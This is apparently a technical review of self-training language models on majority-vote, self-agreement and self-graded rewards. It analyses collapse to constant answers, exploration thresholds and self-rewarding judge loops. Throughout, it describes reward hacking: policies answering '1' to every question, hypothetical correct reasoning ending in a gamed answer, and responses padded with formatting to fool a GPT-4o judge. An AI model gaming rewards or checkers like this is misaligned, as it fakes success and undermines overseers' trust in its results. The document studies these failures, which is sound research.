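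The lead also grows faster as it gets larger. Each step multiplies the ratio of A to B by $e^{p_A-p_B}$, which is 1.22 on the first step and about 2.0 on the fifth. The leader's advantage can't be negative, because $\sum_j p_j^2$ is an average of the probabilities and an average can't exceed the largest value. It is zero only when one answer has probability 1 or when all the answers with nonzero probability are tied.

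If training continues, the probability of the leading answer approaches 1, whether or not that answer is right. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) warn in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* that self-generated rewards based only on final answers, including majority votes, are highly susceptible to reward hacking.

An actual majority vote raises A's probability more than the random vote does. With enough samples, A nearly always wins and earns a reward of 1, so its advantage is 0.5, and a single step raises its probability from 0.50 to 0.73. Lowering entropy has a similar effect. It amounts to rewarding answer $i$ with $\log p_i$. One step of size 1 then squares the probabilities and rescales them, which raises A to 0.66. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same cycle in training, where a popular wrong answer earns the reward and its share of the vote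 grows from round to round.

### Why the early gains are real

Strengthening a model's favourite answers still raises its accuracy if those answers are right often enough. Suppose a model gives its top three answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on each of 100 questions, and the leading answer is right on 70 of them and the runner-up on the other 30. Its accuracy is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 44%. If it learns to give the leading answer every time, its accuracy rises to 70%, because it goes from 50% to 100% on the 70 questions and only from 30% to zero on the other 30. With these probabilities, always giving the leading answer improves average accuracy as long as that answer is right on more than 37.5% of the questions and the runner-up is right on the rest.

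Some of the best-known results of Zuo and colleagues are close to what this arithmetic predicts. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics, on the 30 questions of AIME 2024, a competition exam. Its accuracy rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. At the start of training, the majority answer was right on 37% of the questions, so a model that always gave its original majority answers would have scored about 37%, which is roughly one question below the trained model's score.

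On MATH-500, a larger and easier set of problems, the same model's single answers were right 83.4% of the time after training, compared with 66.4% for a vote over 64 samples before training. Sharpening the answers to each question separately can't produce that gain, so training on some questions must have improved the answers to others.

Wilson and colleagues observed this kind of transfer on problems outside the training set. They trained another model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with majority votes and tested it on 134 hard problems, 66 of which had a wrong majority answer before training. After 20 training steps, 13 of the 66 had a correct majority, about three times as many as would be expected from drawing new samples without training. Only 4.4% of the problems that began with a correct majority lost it.

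Some of the improvement may not come from better mathematics. In an experiment by Zuo and colleagues with a smaller model, the average response to the easiest MATH-500 problems shrank from 2,339 tokens (pieces of words) to 624. Responses were cut off at 3,072 tokens, so a model that often reached the limit could score higher just by learning to finish. Wilson and colleagues also point out that Qwen models improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness. Other model families improved too, but less reliably. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 26.8% to 35.0% on average over four benchmarks, while Mistral-Nemo fell from 0.8% to zero on AIME.

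Gains were also smaller on harder questions. When Zuo and colleagues trained the smaller model separately on each difficulty level of MATH-500, accuracy rose by 45 points on the easiest level and 17 on the hardest. They attribute this to the model's lack of prior knowledge of the harder material. That explanation fits the method, because training reinforces the answers the model already gives most often, and fewer of those are correct when the model knows less.

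### From agreement to a single answer

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) studied what happens after the early gains by training for longer on larger sets of questions. They used majority votes to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets: 12,000 problems from MATH, 919 from past AIME exams, and 17,398 competition problems from DAPO. Each training step used 16 questions, with 32 answers to each. They measured accuracy on three other competition sets and compared it with the accuracy of models trained on the true answers.

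At its peak, majority-vote training roughly doubled the original model's accuracy on every collection. On MATH and AIME, the peak was about as high as with true answers. On DAPO, accuracy at first rose as fast as with true answers and reached about 75% of the level that training on true answers eventually achieved. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while accuracy with true answers kept improving.

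The training reward and the KL divergence from the original model both jumped at the moment the accuracy fell. The jump in KL divergence means that the model's output had changed drastically. After 1,200 steps, the model responded to every prompt with incoherent text followed by the same final answer, 1. A similar collapse occurred on MATH after more than two passes through the data.

Giving the same answer to every question is an optimal policy for this reward. If every sampled answer is 1, the vote is unanimous and every sample gets the maximum reward, just as it would if the model solved every problem correctly. Training can therefore end up with whichever policy is easier to reach, and answering 1 takes no mathematics. In the worked example, the answers to each question would converge on the most common one, but a single network answers all the questions, so it can learn to give the same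 answer to every prompt. This is similar to the hindsight relabelling failure in which the relabeller always picks the grey box as the goal and the predicate returns true for that goal in every state.

The collapsed state is also hard to leave. When all the samples agree, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the vote gives no gradient. Shafayat and colleagues included a penalty for drifting from the original model, but its weight was only 0.001, and it didn't prevent the collapse.

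A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, behaved much the same way. It collapsed on DAPO, remained stable on MATH and had mixed results on AIME. *Co-rewarding* (2025), which proposes a different self-supervised reward, also reports that three other Qwen models trained on MATH declined sharply under majority voting.

### What Shafayat and colleagues tried

The simplest countermeasure was to stop training when accuracy peaked. The peak came at nearly the same step on every test set, so a small set of problems with known answers (1% of DAPO, or about 170 problems) was enough to find it. This works well, but the known answers are an independent signal, which the method was supposed to do without.

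They also froze the labels by having the original model vote once on every question and using those stored answers throughout training. A constant answer of 1 then earns a reward only on questions whose stored label is 1, so the shortcut no longer earns a high reward. Training became much more stable and reached similar accuracy to training with continually updated votes. However, wrong labels are never corrected, so a policy that fits them perfectly will repeat the original model's mistakes.

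Wilson and colleagues report a less favourable result for frozen labels. They found that labels from the original model were nearly as accurate as the current model's votes but produced far less of the update that true answers would have. The two results are not directly comparable, since Shafayat and colleagues measured accuracy after long training and Wilson and colleagues measured individual updates in a short run.

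The last countermeasure was to train on only the easiest third of DAPO. It worked whether the questions were selected by the original model's accuracy, which requires true answers, or by the share of votes for the leading answer, which doesn't. Accuracy did not collapse in three passes through the data, and it reached a level comparable to that from training on all of DAPO with true answers. The reward quickly settled at around 0.9, which left little to gain from further agreement. Shafayat and colleagues suspect this is why the model didn't find the shortcut, but say it still could with more training. The same easy questions also protected Qwen3-14B-Base.

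Training on only the 30 questions of AIME 2024 didn't make accuracy collapse either. Accuracy stayed high even though the model settled on a single response to nearly every question, as the reward encourages. The researchers conjecture that with so few questions, the model quickly reaches agreement on each one and then has nothing more to learn, whereas a stream of new questions keeps pushing it towards a habit that produces agreement on any question.

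### Answers that don't follow from the reasoning

In the collapse on DAPO, the reasoning disappeared along with the right answers. A collapse could also leave the reasoning intact. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model could exploit a majority vote by answering 0 to every mathematics problem. It could do this even after correctly reasoning that the answer is 12. If all its samples ended in 0, they would agree and earn the full reward.

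This would work because the vote compares only final answers. Once all the samples end in 0, the reward doesn't depend on what comes before it, so training neither encourages nor discourages correct reasoning. Judged by its final answers alone, the model would seem unable to solve the problems, even though its full responses could still contain the solutions.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) defines *reasoning faithfulness* as how far a model's intermediate steps logically support its final answer. Among the models studied, faithfulness before training predicted which ones would improve on new problems under a weak reward better than variety of output did. Models that reached their maximum training reward quickly tended to give correct answers that their reasoning did not justify. The imagined model that answers 0 has the opposite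 fault, with sound reasoning and a wrong answer.

Zhang and colleagues propose rewarding the reasoning as well. At each step of a response, their method measures the probability the model assigns to that response's final answer, compared with the other answers it sampled. If some responses to a question end in 12 and others reason towards 12 but end in 0, the second group should score poorly. When every response ends in 0, however, there is no other answer to compare it with. And since the probabilities come from the model in training, a model that has learned to assign 0 a high probability at every step could score well even while some responses still end in other answers.

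### Can a wrong pseudo-label still teach something?

On AIME 2024, accuracy improved even though only 37% of the pseudo-labels were right at the start of training. Zuo and colleagues explain this partly by what they call a "Lucky Hit". A wrong answer correctly gets a reward of 0 as long as it differs from the pseudo-label, even if the pseudo-label is wrong too. The pseudo-label is the most common answer, which at the start made up only 16.6% of the samples, so most wrong answers differed from it and 92% of the rewards were correct.

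This figure overstates how much the model can learn from the rewards. Suppose the true answer to a question is 12, which the model gives in 5% of samples. The pseudo-label is 7, which it gives in 17%, and the other 78% are scattered over many wrong answers. The scattered answers correctly get 0, so 78% of the rewards are right. But the two answers that matter most get the wrong rewards, 0 for 12 and 1 for 7. Giving every sample a reward of 0 would be right 95% of the time, yet the model would learn nothing from it.

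The negative feedback doesn't help the right answer on that question either. The average reward is 0.17, so the right answer, 12, has an advantage of −0.17, the same as every scattered wrong answer. A natural-gradient step shrinks the probabilities of all these answers by the same factor and raises only the probability of 7. If the vote is treated as a faulty checker, as in Rad and colleagues' analysis, it accepts none of the right answers and about 18% of the wrong ones, which is the condition under which wrong answers take over.

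Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) dispute the explanation in *From the Inside Out*, arguing that what Zuo and colleagues call a Lucky Hit is a form of reward hacking and a major reason why training converges quickly and then stops improving. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2024 and tracked the share of samples that gave the most common answer. This share rose much faster under voting than under true labels, without a matching rise in accuracy. Accuracy levelled off when the share reached its limit, at around step 125.

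Growing agreement alone isn't evidence of hacking, since a model that learns to be right every time also agrees with itself. The accuracy gap between training on votes and training on true labels is better evidence. Voting took the model from 7.5% to 22.1% on AIME 2024, while true labels took it to 62.7%. Part of that gap must be memorisation, because the model given true labels trained on the answers to the test questions. On MATH-500, voting reached 80.4% and true labels 90.8%. Zuo and colleagues had found the two nearly equal on MATH-500 with a different model, so the disagreement is partly about which questions to look at. Voting does almost as well as true labels where the majority answer is usually right, and falls far behind otherwise.

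As a remedy, Yang, Xia and colleagues propose giving less weight to questions on which the samples contain very few distinct answers. Combined with a vote weighted by the model's confidence, this raised average accuracy over three benchmarks from 51.6% to 53.8%, compared with 78.7% for true labels. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects to the vote itself, because reducing dozens of samples to one winner discards the information in the other answers. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the reward is reliable only while the correct answer holds the majority. Its method therefore monitors, for each question, how dominant the leading answer is and how often the pseudo-label changes.

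### Errors that cancel

Wilson and colleagues give a better argument for tolerating wrong labels. Each update adds the gradients from hundreds of questions, and a question's own gradient accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. If wrong labels push the model in unrelated directions, their combined effect grows only with the square root of the number of questions. The push that the questions share grows in proportion to their number, so it dominates in a large batch.

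They tested this on five models by computing two updates from the same samples, one using majority votes and the other using true labels. They compared the updates by their cosine, which is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. After they corrected for sampling noise, the cosine was 1 within the margin of error for every model.

A further experiment on one of the models tested the effect of the pattern of errors separately from their number. When the researchers flipped 20% of the true rewards at random, the cosine stayed at about 1. When they flipped the same share according to the length of the response, it fell to 0.29, and when they flipped 31% this way, it was negative. The cosine was also below 1 for rewards that favour the same kind of response on every question, at 0.96 for the random vote and 0.90 for a reward based on self-certainty.

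The comparison excludes questions where true labels give every sample the same reward, because these produce no gradient to compare with. This removed 92 of the 256 questions for the main model. If all the samples are wrong, true labels leave the model unchanged, but a vote can still reward the most common mistake. The argument also gives no reason to expect that training will avoid a constant answer, which is an error shared by every question. Wilson and colleagues expect self-generated labels to fail when errors are shared.

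Training on majority votes and training on true labels also didn't produce equally good models, even though their updates agreed at each step. After 20 steps, majority votes had raised the share of MATH-500 problems with a correct majority answer from 74.7% to 77.2%, while true labels had raised it to 84.5%. The entropy of the model trained on votes rose sharply after step 15. Wilson and colleagues did not analyse that stage, and their runs were far shorter than the 400 to 600 steps after which accuracy on DAPO began to fall.

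## What decides whether training on self-agreement collapses

Majority-vote training made a model answer 1 to every question in the DAPO set, yet the same method stayed stable on 30 exam questions. Much of the difference comes from how the model's answers are distributed at the start, how strongly training keeps them varied, and how many problems the same model is trained on.

### The answers a model starts with

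He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, study training on problems whose answers could be checked but are withheld from the model. They prove that when the reward is agreement with the majority vote, training on a single question drives the probability of the leading answer to 1, even with a KL penalty on each update. If the reward stayed fixed for one round, the best policy under a penalty of strength $\beta$ would multiply the odds of that answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta=1$, a probability of 0.30 becomes 0.54 after one round, 0.76 after two and 0.90 after three. Real updates raise the probability by less, but it still approaches 1 because the penalty in each round is measured from the latest policy. A penalty measured from the original model would limit the total increase in the odds to a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, but at the weight of 0.001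 that Shafayat and colleagues used, that factor is $e^{1000}$, so the limit would have almost no effect.

The proof assumes that the same answer keeps winning and that every update makes some progress. He et al. checked both assumptions on four MATH-500 questions, training on one question at a time with 1,024 samples per vote. On each question, the winning answer stayed the same, and its share of the vote rose from between 7% and 15% to at least 98.5% in 50 steps.

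In another experiment, the researchers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model separately on each of 25 questions, rewarding responses to which the model itself gave a high probability. They tracked its greedy response, which takes the most probable word at every step. Training changed the greedy response from wrong to right on two questions and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, it only raised the probability of the answer the model already favored. On the two corrected questions, the sampled response with the highest reward was usually right even while the greedy response was still wrong.

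When the same model trained on all of DAPO, majority voting at first matched or beat training on true answers, then failed as it had for Shafayat and colleagues. The researchers tried five rewards computed from the model's own output, and varied the sampling temperature, update batch size, KL penalty and number of samples. Training eventually failed in nearly every setting, and even the most stable runs collapsed at roughly 1,000 steps. Rewarding the raw probability of a response tended to make responses very short, while entropy rewards often led the model to pad them with repeated words.

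He et al. conclude that these rewards help as long as the model's confidence tracks correctness and fail when it doesn't. To compare starting models, they counted the training steps until fewer than 1% of the vote's rewards matched the true ones. This happens when nearly all the samples agree on a wrong answer, so almost every sample gets a reward of 1 when the true reward is 0. Of seven models, the first to collapse lasted 34 steps, and ordinary training on true answers raised its AIME 2024 score by 0.4 points. The last to collapse lasted 383 steps, and the same ordinary training raised its score by 17.1 points. Among the models in between, later collapse also went with larger gains, apart from one tie.

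This is good evidence that the starting model matters, but five of the seven were Qwen models, and the models differed in more than how well confidence tracked correctness. The researchers also say their measure needs no true answers, but this seems to conflict with its definition, which compares the rewards from the vote with the true rewards.

### How much exploration prevents collapse

Designers can add a term to the training that keeps the model's answers varied. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, call any such term exploration and calculate how strong it must be. They consider one question with $n$ possible answers. The reward for an answer is the probability that another sample agrees with it, which is the random vote from the earlier three-answer example. A second term, of strength $c$, pulls the policy towards the uniform one, in which every answer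 has probability $1/n$. Each answer has a logit $z_i$, the number from which the model computes its probability, and the logit changes at the rate

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt}=p_i\Big(p_i-\sum_j p_j^2\Big)+c\Big(\frac1n-p_i\Big)$$

The first part raises answers that earn more than the average reward. The second lowers any answer whose probability is above $1/n$.

Suppose one answer leads with probability $M$ and the others share the rest equally. Subtracting the rate for one of the others from the rate for the leader shows that the leader gains ground exactly when

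$$\frac{n}{n-1}\,M(1-M)>c$$

The left side is $1/n$ when all answers are equally likely. It rises to a maximum of $\frac{n}{4(n-1)}$ when the leading answer has probability 1/2, then falls to zero as that probability approaches 1. If $c$ is below $1/n$, any small lead grows, and only collapsed policies are stable. If $c$ is above $\frac{n}{4(n-1)}$, every lead shrinks, and only the uniform policy is stable. Between these two values, the outcome depends on the starting probabilities.

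With ten answers, the boundaries are 0.10 and 0.278. At $c=0.2$, a leader that starts at 0.20 gives 0.178 on the left side, which is less than $c$, so its lead disappears. A leader that starts at 0.30 gives 0.233, so its lead grows until the two sides balance at 0.76. The tipping point is a starting value of about 0.235.

| Strength $c$ | Leader starts at 0.20 and ends at | Leader starts at 0.30 and ends at |
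|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.76 |
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Preventing collapse takes the least exploration early in training. The exploration strength must exceed 0.178 when the leading answer has a probability of 0.20, and 0.278 once that probability reaches one half. But preventing collapse this way leaves the policy giving every answer the same probability. If the leading answer was right and started at 0.20, the model's accuracy on the question falls by half, to 0.10.

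These boundaries apply only to the agreement reward. For groups of 16 samples and ten answers, Hwang and Hwang calculate boundaries of 0.0875 and 0.243 for the agreement reward and 0.363 and 0.766 for the majority vote. A strength of 0.3 would therefore undo any collapse under the agreement reward but would be too weak to prevent one under the majority vote. They also show that raising the sampling temperature changes how fast the policy collapses but not whether it does. This fits the tuning experiments by He and colleagues, in which a higher temperature kept majority voting stable for longer but lowered its peak.

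Hwang and Hwang tested the theory on a language model that answered 64 ten-option questions with a single letter each. They let the model collapse under the agreement reward and then slowly raised $c$. In all four runs, its answers spread out again at the predicted value of $c$, 0.243, or within one measurement of it. When they held $c$ fixed instead, the model recovered at somewhat lower values, perhaps because the questions shared parameters, which the theory leaves out.

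### Before or after GRPO's division

Many experiments on majority voting use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which divides each sample's advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Hwang and Hwang compare adding an exploration bonus for rare answers before and after that division. In a group of $G$ samples, an answer given $N$ times earns a bonus of $-\ln(N/G)$ multiplied by a coefficient.

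Suppose seven samples in a group of eight agree. The vote gives those seven a reward of 1 and the eighth a reward of 0. Before it is multiplied by its coefficient, the bonus is $\ln 8\approx2.08$ for the eighth sample and $\ln(8/7)\approx0.13$ for each of the others, a difference of 1.95. If the bonus is added to the reward before the division, the eighth sample gets the higher reward when the coefficient is above $1/1.95\approx0.514$. The division then scales the gap but can't reverse it.

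A bonus added after the division needs a larger coefficient to outweigh the vote. The vote's rewards are nearly all the same, so their standard deviation is only 0.33, and dividing by it widens the vote's gap from 1 to 3.02. The bonus isn't divided, so its coefficient must exceed 3.02/1.95, or about 1.55. If the model's answers are still varied, the coefficient can be slightly lower, about 1.375 on questions with free-form answers, because the rewards in each group vary more and the division widens the gap less. For a nearly collapsed model, the division multiplies the gap by $G/\sqrt{G-1}$, so with groups of 64 the bonus would need to be about eight times as strong after the division as before it.

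Hwang and Hwang tested both placements by training a small mathematics model on 128 MATH-500 problems for 200 steps. They used the true answers to select the problems so that the model's initial majority answer was wrong on half of them. A problem counted as collapsed if at least 95% of its answers were the same. With voting alone, between 66% and 79% of the problems collapsed, excluding those that were nearly unanimous from the start. Adding a bonus with a coefficient of 0.6 before the division cut this to at most 2%, but adding it after the division left it at 62% to 77%. Tests with other coefficients placed the threshold between 0.45 and 0.6 before the division and between 1.2 and 1.8 after it, as predicted.

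Preventing collapse kept more correct answers among the samples. With the bonus, at least one of 32 samples was right on 71.0% of the problems, compared with 56.1% without it. But a single answer was right only 36.5% of the time with the bonus, compared with 48.1% for voting alone and 35.4% before training. The 48.1% is close to the 50% the model would get by always giving its original majority answer.

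The extra correct answers are useful only if something can pick them out. When a separate model trained to grade reasoning chose among 32 samples, accuracy was 60.3% for the untrained model, 56.9% after training with the bonus, and 52.6% after training without it. Both kinds of training therefore lowered accuracy under this selection method, but the drop was smaller with the bonus.

### Why exploration can't correct a wrong majority

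Hwang and Hwang also prove that exploration which treats all answers alike never changes their ranking by probability. Such exploration includes smoothing towards the uniform policy, an entropy bonus and the bonus for rare answers. To overtake the leader, another answer would first have to match its probability. By symmetry, two answers with equal probability receive the same update, so they would stay equal. Running the smooth process backwards shows that they must also have been equal from the start, which contradicts the initial lead.

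Suppose a wrong answer starts at 30%, the right one at 20%, and eight other answers share the rest. With smoothing below 0.10, the wrong answer ends up with nearly all the probability. Above 0.278, both answers end up at 10%. No amount of smoothing puts the right answer ahead. Exploration can keep the right answer available for another method to select, but a model that gives its most common answer will still be wrong.

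The proof covers the average update on a single question in isolation. Shared parameters can break the symmetry, since training on one question can favour a particular answer to another. This sometimes helps. For example, Wilson and colleagues found that 13 of 66 wrong majority answers became right. In the letter test, the answers to some collapsed questions switched from one letter to another, and most of the 64 questions ended up with the same letter.

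### How one answer spreads across problems

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains how different problems come to share one answer. In the simplest model, there are $N$ problems with yes-or-no answers. The logit of "yes" on problem $i$ is

$$z_i=u_i+\lambda v$$

where $u_i$ belongs to that problem alone, $v$ affects every problem, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the shared effect. In a language model, $v$ could be a general preference for short answers or for a particular number.

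If $p$ is the probability of "yes" and three samples vote, the average push towards "yes" is

$$F=p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

The push is positive when "yes" is the more likely answer and negative when "no" is. Suppose the probability of "yes" is 60% on half the problems and 40% on the other half. Their pushes are 0.048 and −0.048, which cancel in the shared parameter $v$. If chance raises every probability by two points, to 62% and 42%, the pushes become 0.057 and −0.039. Their sum is now positive, so $v$ moves further towards "yes", which also makes "yes" more likely on the problems that had leaned towards "no".

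Problems on which the model is confident have the opposite effect. At probabilities of 90% and 10%, the pushes are 0.072 and −0.072. Raising both probabilities by one point changes the pushes to 0.067 and −0.076, which sum to −0.009 and so work against the shift. The effect reverses when the favoured answer's probability is 79%. Below that, a stronger preference produces a stronger push, so a shared tilt grows. Above it, the push weakens as the model nears certainty.

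### Why more problems make collapse likelier

All problems eventually cross the 79% line if they are left to sharpen separately. Collapse depends on whether the shared tilt becomes large enough to change their answers before they cross it. Each problem's own parameter changes only when that problem comes up, so the time to reach the line grows in proportion to $N$. The shared parameter changes with every batch, and its growth rate does not depend on $N$, so the tilt has longer to grow when there are more problems.

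Ding shows that the tilt grows by a factor of $e^\Lambda$ before the problems cross the line, where

$$\Lambda=\lambda^2N\ln\frac{0.096}{F_0}$$

$F_0$ is the initial push towards the favoured answer, and it is at most 0.096. In simulations, collapse became likely when $\Lambda$ reached about 2.6, by which point a chance tilt had grown roughly fourteenfold. If each favoured answer starts at 62% and $\lambda$ is 0.1, the threshold is about 510 problems by the formula and 536 in simulations. In simulated runs above the threshold, the reward reached 1 while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, because every problem got the same answer.

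The starting distribution also matters. With the same $\lambda$, the threshold was 189 problems when the favoured answers started at 54%, and 8,740 when they started at 75%. When they started above 80%, none of the favoured answers changed, even when Ding trained some of the models ten times longer. This could explain why Shafayat and colleagues avoided collapse by training on the easiest third of DAPO, where the model's answers agreed more at the start.

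He and colleagues had already seen the effect of training-set size in a language model. They trained on subsets of DAPO ranging from 32 to 16,384 problems, always for 600 steps with 32 problems per step. Training remained stable with 32 or 128 problems but led to reward hacking with 512 or more. The model saw each problem 600 times in the 32-problem subset, but only about 38 times in the 512-problem subset. Repeating a few problems many times was therefore safer than training on more problems fewer times, as the race between the two kinds of parameter predicts.

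Their explanation is that training on a few problems changes the model only locally. The KL divergence from the original model was about twice as high after training on 512 problems as after training on 32. In one run, they chose 32 problems for which nearly all the initial majority answers were wrong, and the model still improved on AIME 2024. They conclude that test-time training on small sets is comparatively safe. Training on the 40 questions of another competition, AMC 2023, also raised accuracy without collapse.

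Ding did not test the theory on a pretrained language model. The closest test trained a small Transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. Training used true answers briefly, then majority votes alone. In one version, the network's output was the difference between its score for the original digits and its score with the two halves swapped. A general preference for "yes" raises both scores equally, so it cancels out. None of the 168 runs of this version collapsed, but 335 of 336 runs did when Ding put a strong shared preference back in.

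That is strong evidence that the shared preference caused the collapse. Predicting collapse was harder. In 71% of cases, forecasts based on the network before voting began were right about whether most runs would collapse, but always predicting collapse would have been right in 73%. The forecasts ranked the risks well but usually underestimated them, partly because training changed how strongly the problems affected one another.

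### Balanced answers at chance accuracy

If collapse means that every problem gets the same answer, rewarding variety across the batch is a natural remedy. Ding adds a bonus for the entropy of the average answer, which is highest when "yes" and "no" are equally common overall. The model can still become certain of its answer to each problem. A bonus weight above one half was enough to stop the shared tilt from growing at any level of confidence, and in the simple model it prevented collapse and preserved accuracy.

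In the Transformer, the bonus prevented collapse onto one answer but not the loss of accuracy. Seven of the eight runs without the bonus collapsed, while none of the 24 runs with a bonus weight of one half or more did. Even with the bonus, accuracy fell from 82% to about 50%, the level of guessing.

The simple model has one shared parameter, but a network can shift its answers together in many ways. For example, it could learn to say "yes" whenever the fourth digit is odd. That rule produces a balanced mix of answers, so the bonus has no effect on it, and the vote reinforces it just as it would a general preference for "yes". Ding found several shared directions of this kind in the network before it was trained on votes. Once the bonus had suppressed the strongest, the next could take over. The rules the networks learned matched no simple feature of the digits more than 58% of the time. In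 this worst form of partial collapse, the answers still vary but carry no information about the task.

Ding concludes that a full remedy would have to suppress every shared direction that doesn't support the model's current predictions. That remedy would still not correct wrong predictions.

### When the model checks its answers

Correcting a wrong majority requires a reward that can favour an answer few samples gave. He et al. had the model check its own work on Countdown, where it must combine given numbers to reach a target. Getting 22 from 3, 5 and 7 takes some searching, but checking that 3 × 5 + 7 = 22 takes one calculation. After writing a solution, the model was asked in a second prompt whether the solution was correct, and its verdict served as the reward. If one sample in eight is right, this check can reward that sample and reject the other seven, whereas a majority vote can reward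 the most common mistake.

They trained models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 4,000 of these problems. Both reached higher accuracy on new problems with self-verification than with an entropy reward. At around step 200, the share of correct verdicts dropped, which the researchers attribute to the policy trying to exploit the checker. That share then recovered and settled above one half, while the share of correct solutions rose throughout. Models already trained to follow instructions started from a higher level and depended less on the wording of the checking prompt.

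The recovery is encouraging, but the runs lasted only 500 to 600 steps, while the most stable self-agreement runs went roughly 1,000 steps without collapsing. The researchers classify self-verification as an external reward and argue that an arithmetic checker stays equally reliable however good the model's solutions become. That is true of a program that evaluates the expression, but here the checker was the model being trained, so an update that changed how it solved problems could also change which solutions it accepted.

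## Models whose own grades set their reward

A single calculation can check a Countdown solution, but none settles whether a letter is well written, so a judge has to grade it. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had a language model grade its own responses and trained it on the results. They started from Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter model, and first trained it on 3,200 human-written responses and 1,630 examples of grading. Each later round had five steps:

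1. A separate, fixed model writes new requests.
2. The model in training writes four responses to each request.
3. The same model grades each response out of 5 against written criteria such as relevance and clarity. It does this three times, and the average counts.
4. The responses with the highest and lowest grades form a pair, unless they tie.
5. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the model so that the higher-graded response in each pair becomes more likely relative to the other. The updated model then writes and grades the next round.

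After two rounds, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4, had risen from 9.9% to 20.4%. Its grading also seemed to improve. It ranked pairs of responses as people did 81.7% of the time, up from 78.7%, although neither round added grading examples. But the average length of its responses also grew, from 1,092 to 2,552. Yuan and colleagues note that longer responses tend to get higher ratings, and they leave open whether their method can lead to reward hacking.

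### Exploited judges and drifting judges

A model's average grade for its own work can rise because the work has improved, but it can also rise because of two faults. The policy may have learned to write answers that the judge overrates (an *exploited judge*), or the judge may have begun to grade the same answers more leniently (a *drifting judge*).

Separating exploitation of the judge from drift in the judge requires copies of the original judge and the original answers. Suppose the original judge passed 60% of the original answers, the trained model passes 90% of its own new answers, and true accuracy has not changed. If the original judge passes 85% of the new answers, exploitation accounts for 25 of the 30 points and drift for the other 5. Having the trained judge grade the original answers measures its drift more directly.

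Whether training encourages leniency depends on what the update acts on. Suppose a model responds to question $x$ with answer $y$, then writes a grade $g$, which becomes its reward. In REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method, the update from one attempt is proportional to

$$(g-b)\big[\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)+\nabla\log\pi(g\mid x,y)\big]$$

where $b$ is a running average of earlier rewards. The term in $y$ makes answers with above-average grades more likely, which can lead to exploitation. The term in $g$ makes above-average grades more likely for the same answer, which is drift. If the model gives an answer 0.6 half the time and 1.0 the other half, and $b$ is 0.8, every 1.0 makes another 1.0 more likely and every 0.6 makes another 0.6 less likely. The answer can stay exactly as it was.

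The term in $g$ disappears when the judge is fixed. It is also absent from the loop that Yuan and colleagues built, because DPO trained the model on the responses and not on the grades. That training did not reward leniency, since adding a point to every grade leaves the same response on top. The judge's grading could still drift as a side effect, because the judge shared all its weights with the policy. The comparison with human rankings would not detect a uniform shift in the grades, because it checks only the order of responses.

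### What policies do to a fixed judge

Several later projects kept the judge fixed, which rules out drift. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) adapts the self-rewarding method for one of its baselines by using a frozen copy of the original model as the judge.

In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 7B on Countdown, with the original model as judge, and compared four prompts for the judge. The judge saw only the final answer, so the policy could not add persuasive commentary. At first the judge rejected nearly all wrong solutions under every prompt. As training continued, the policy learned to exploit the judge under the three less explicit prompts, and its rewards diverged from its true results. Under the most explicit prompt, the model improved by about 20% over its starting point, as it did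 when a program checked the solutions.

A fixed judge may limit how much the policy can improve. When the same model wrote practice integration problems, solved them and graded the solutions, its score on a university integration contest rose by 8 points to 43% and then levelled off. Simonds and colleagues think the judge's limits probably caused the plateau. They suggest updating the judge and policy together, which would make drift possible again.

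A policy can exploit a stronger judge too. In *When the Judge Gets Played* (2026), GPT-4o supplied the reward for a four-billion-parameter model. Around step 400, the smaller model's judged accuracy on a separate set of factual questions jumped from about 5% to about 95%. It had learned to fill its responses with headings, bullet points and bold text, and only 6.7% of the responses marked correct contained the reference answer. Multiplying 95% by 6.7% gives an accuracy of about 6%, so almost none of the rise was real. No other model or reward mixture in the same series of runs behaved this way.

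Better judges seem to limit reward hacking. Across 12 pairings of judge and policy, *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) finds a correlation of −0.69 (interval −0.94 to −0.14) between the depth of the hacking and the judge's initial ability to score right answers above wrong ones. There are too few pairings to separate the effect of the judge's skill from that of its lead over the policy. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) takes part of the reward from an independent, rule-based checker, because its policy predicts what a computer environment will return and can raise its score by praising itself in the prediction.

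### Training a model to judge its own judgements

Yuan and colleagues' loop did not directly train the judge after the start. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) adds this training by giving the same model a third role, that of "meta-judge". The model grades each response 11 times, then compares pairs of its own judgements of that response to pick the more accurate one. DPO makes judgements like the winner more likely. The method also favours shorter responses when grades are close, to stop responses from growing longer. The paper attributes this growth to the judge's preference for long responses.

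Over four rounds of training as both policy and judge, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model improved its length-adjusted win rate on a standard test from 22.9% to 39.4%. Self-rewarding with the same length control reached 35.5%, so training the judge seems to have helped the policy.

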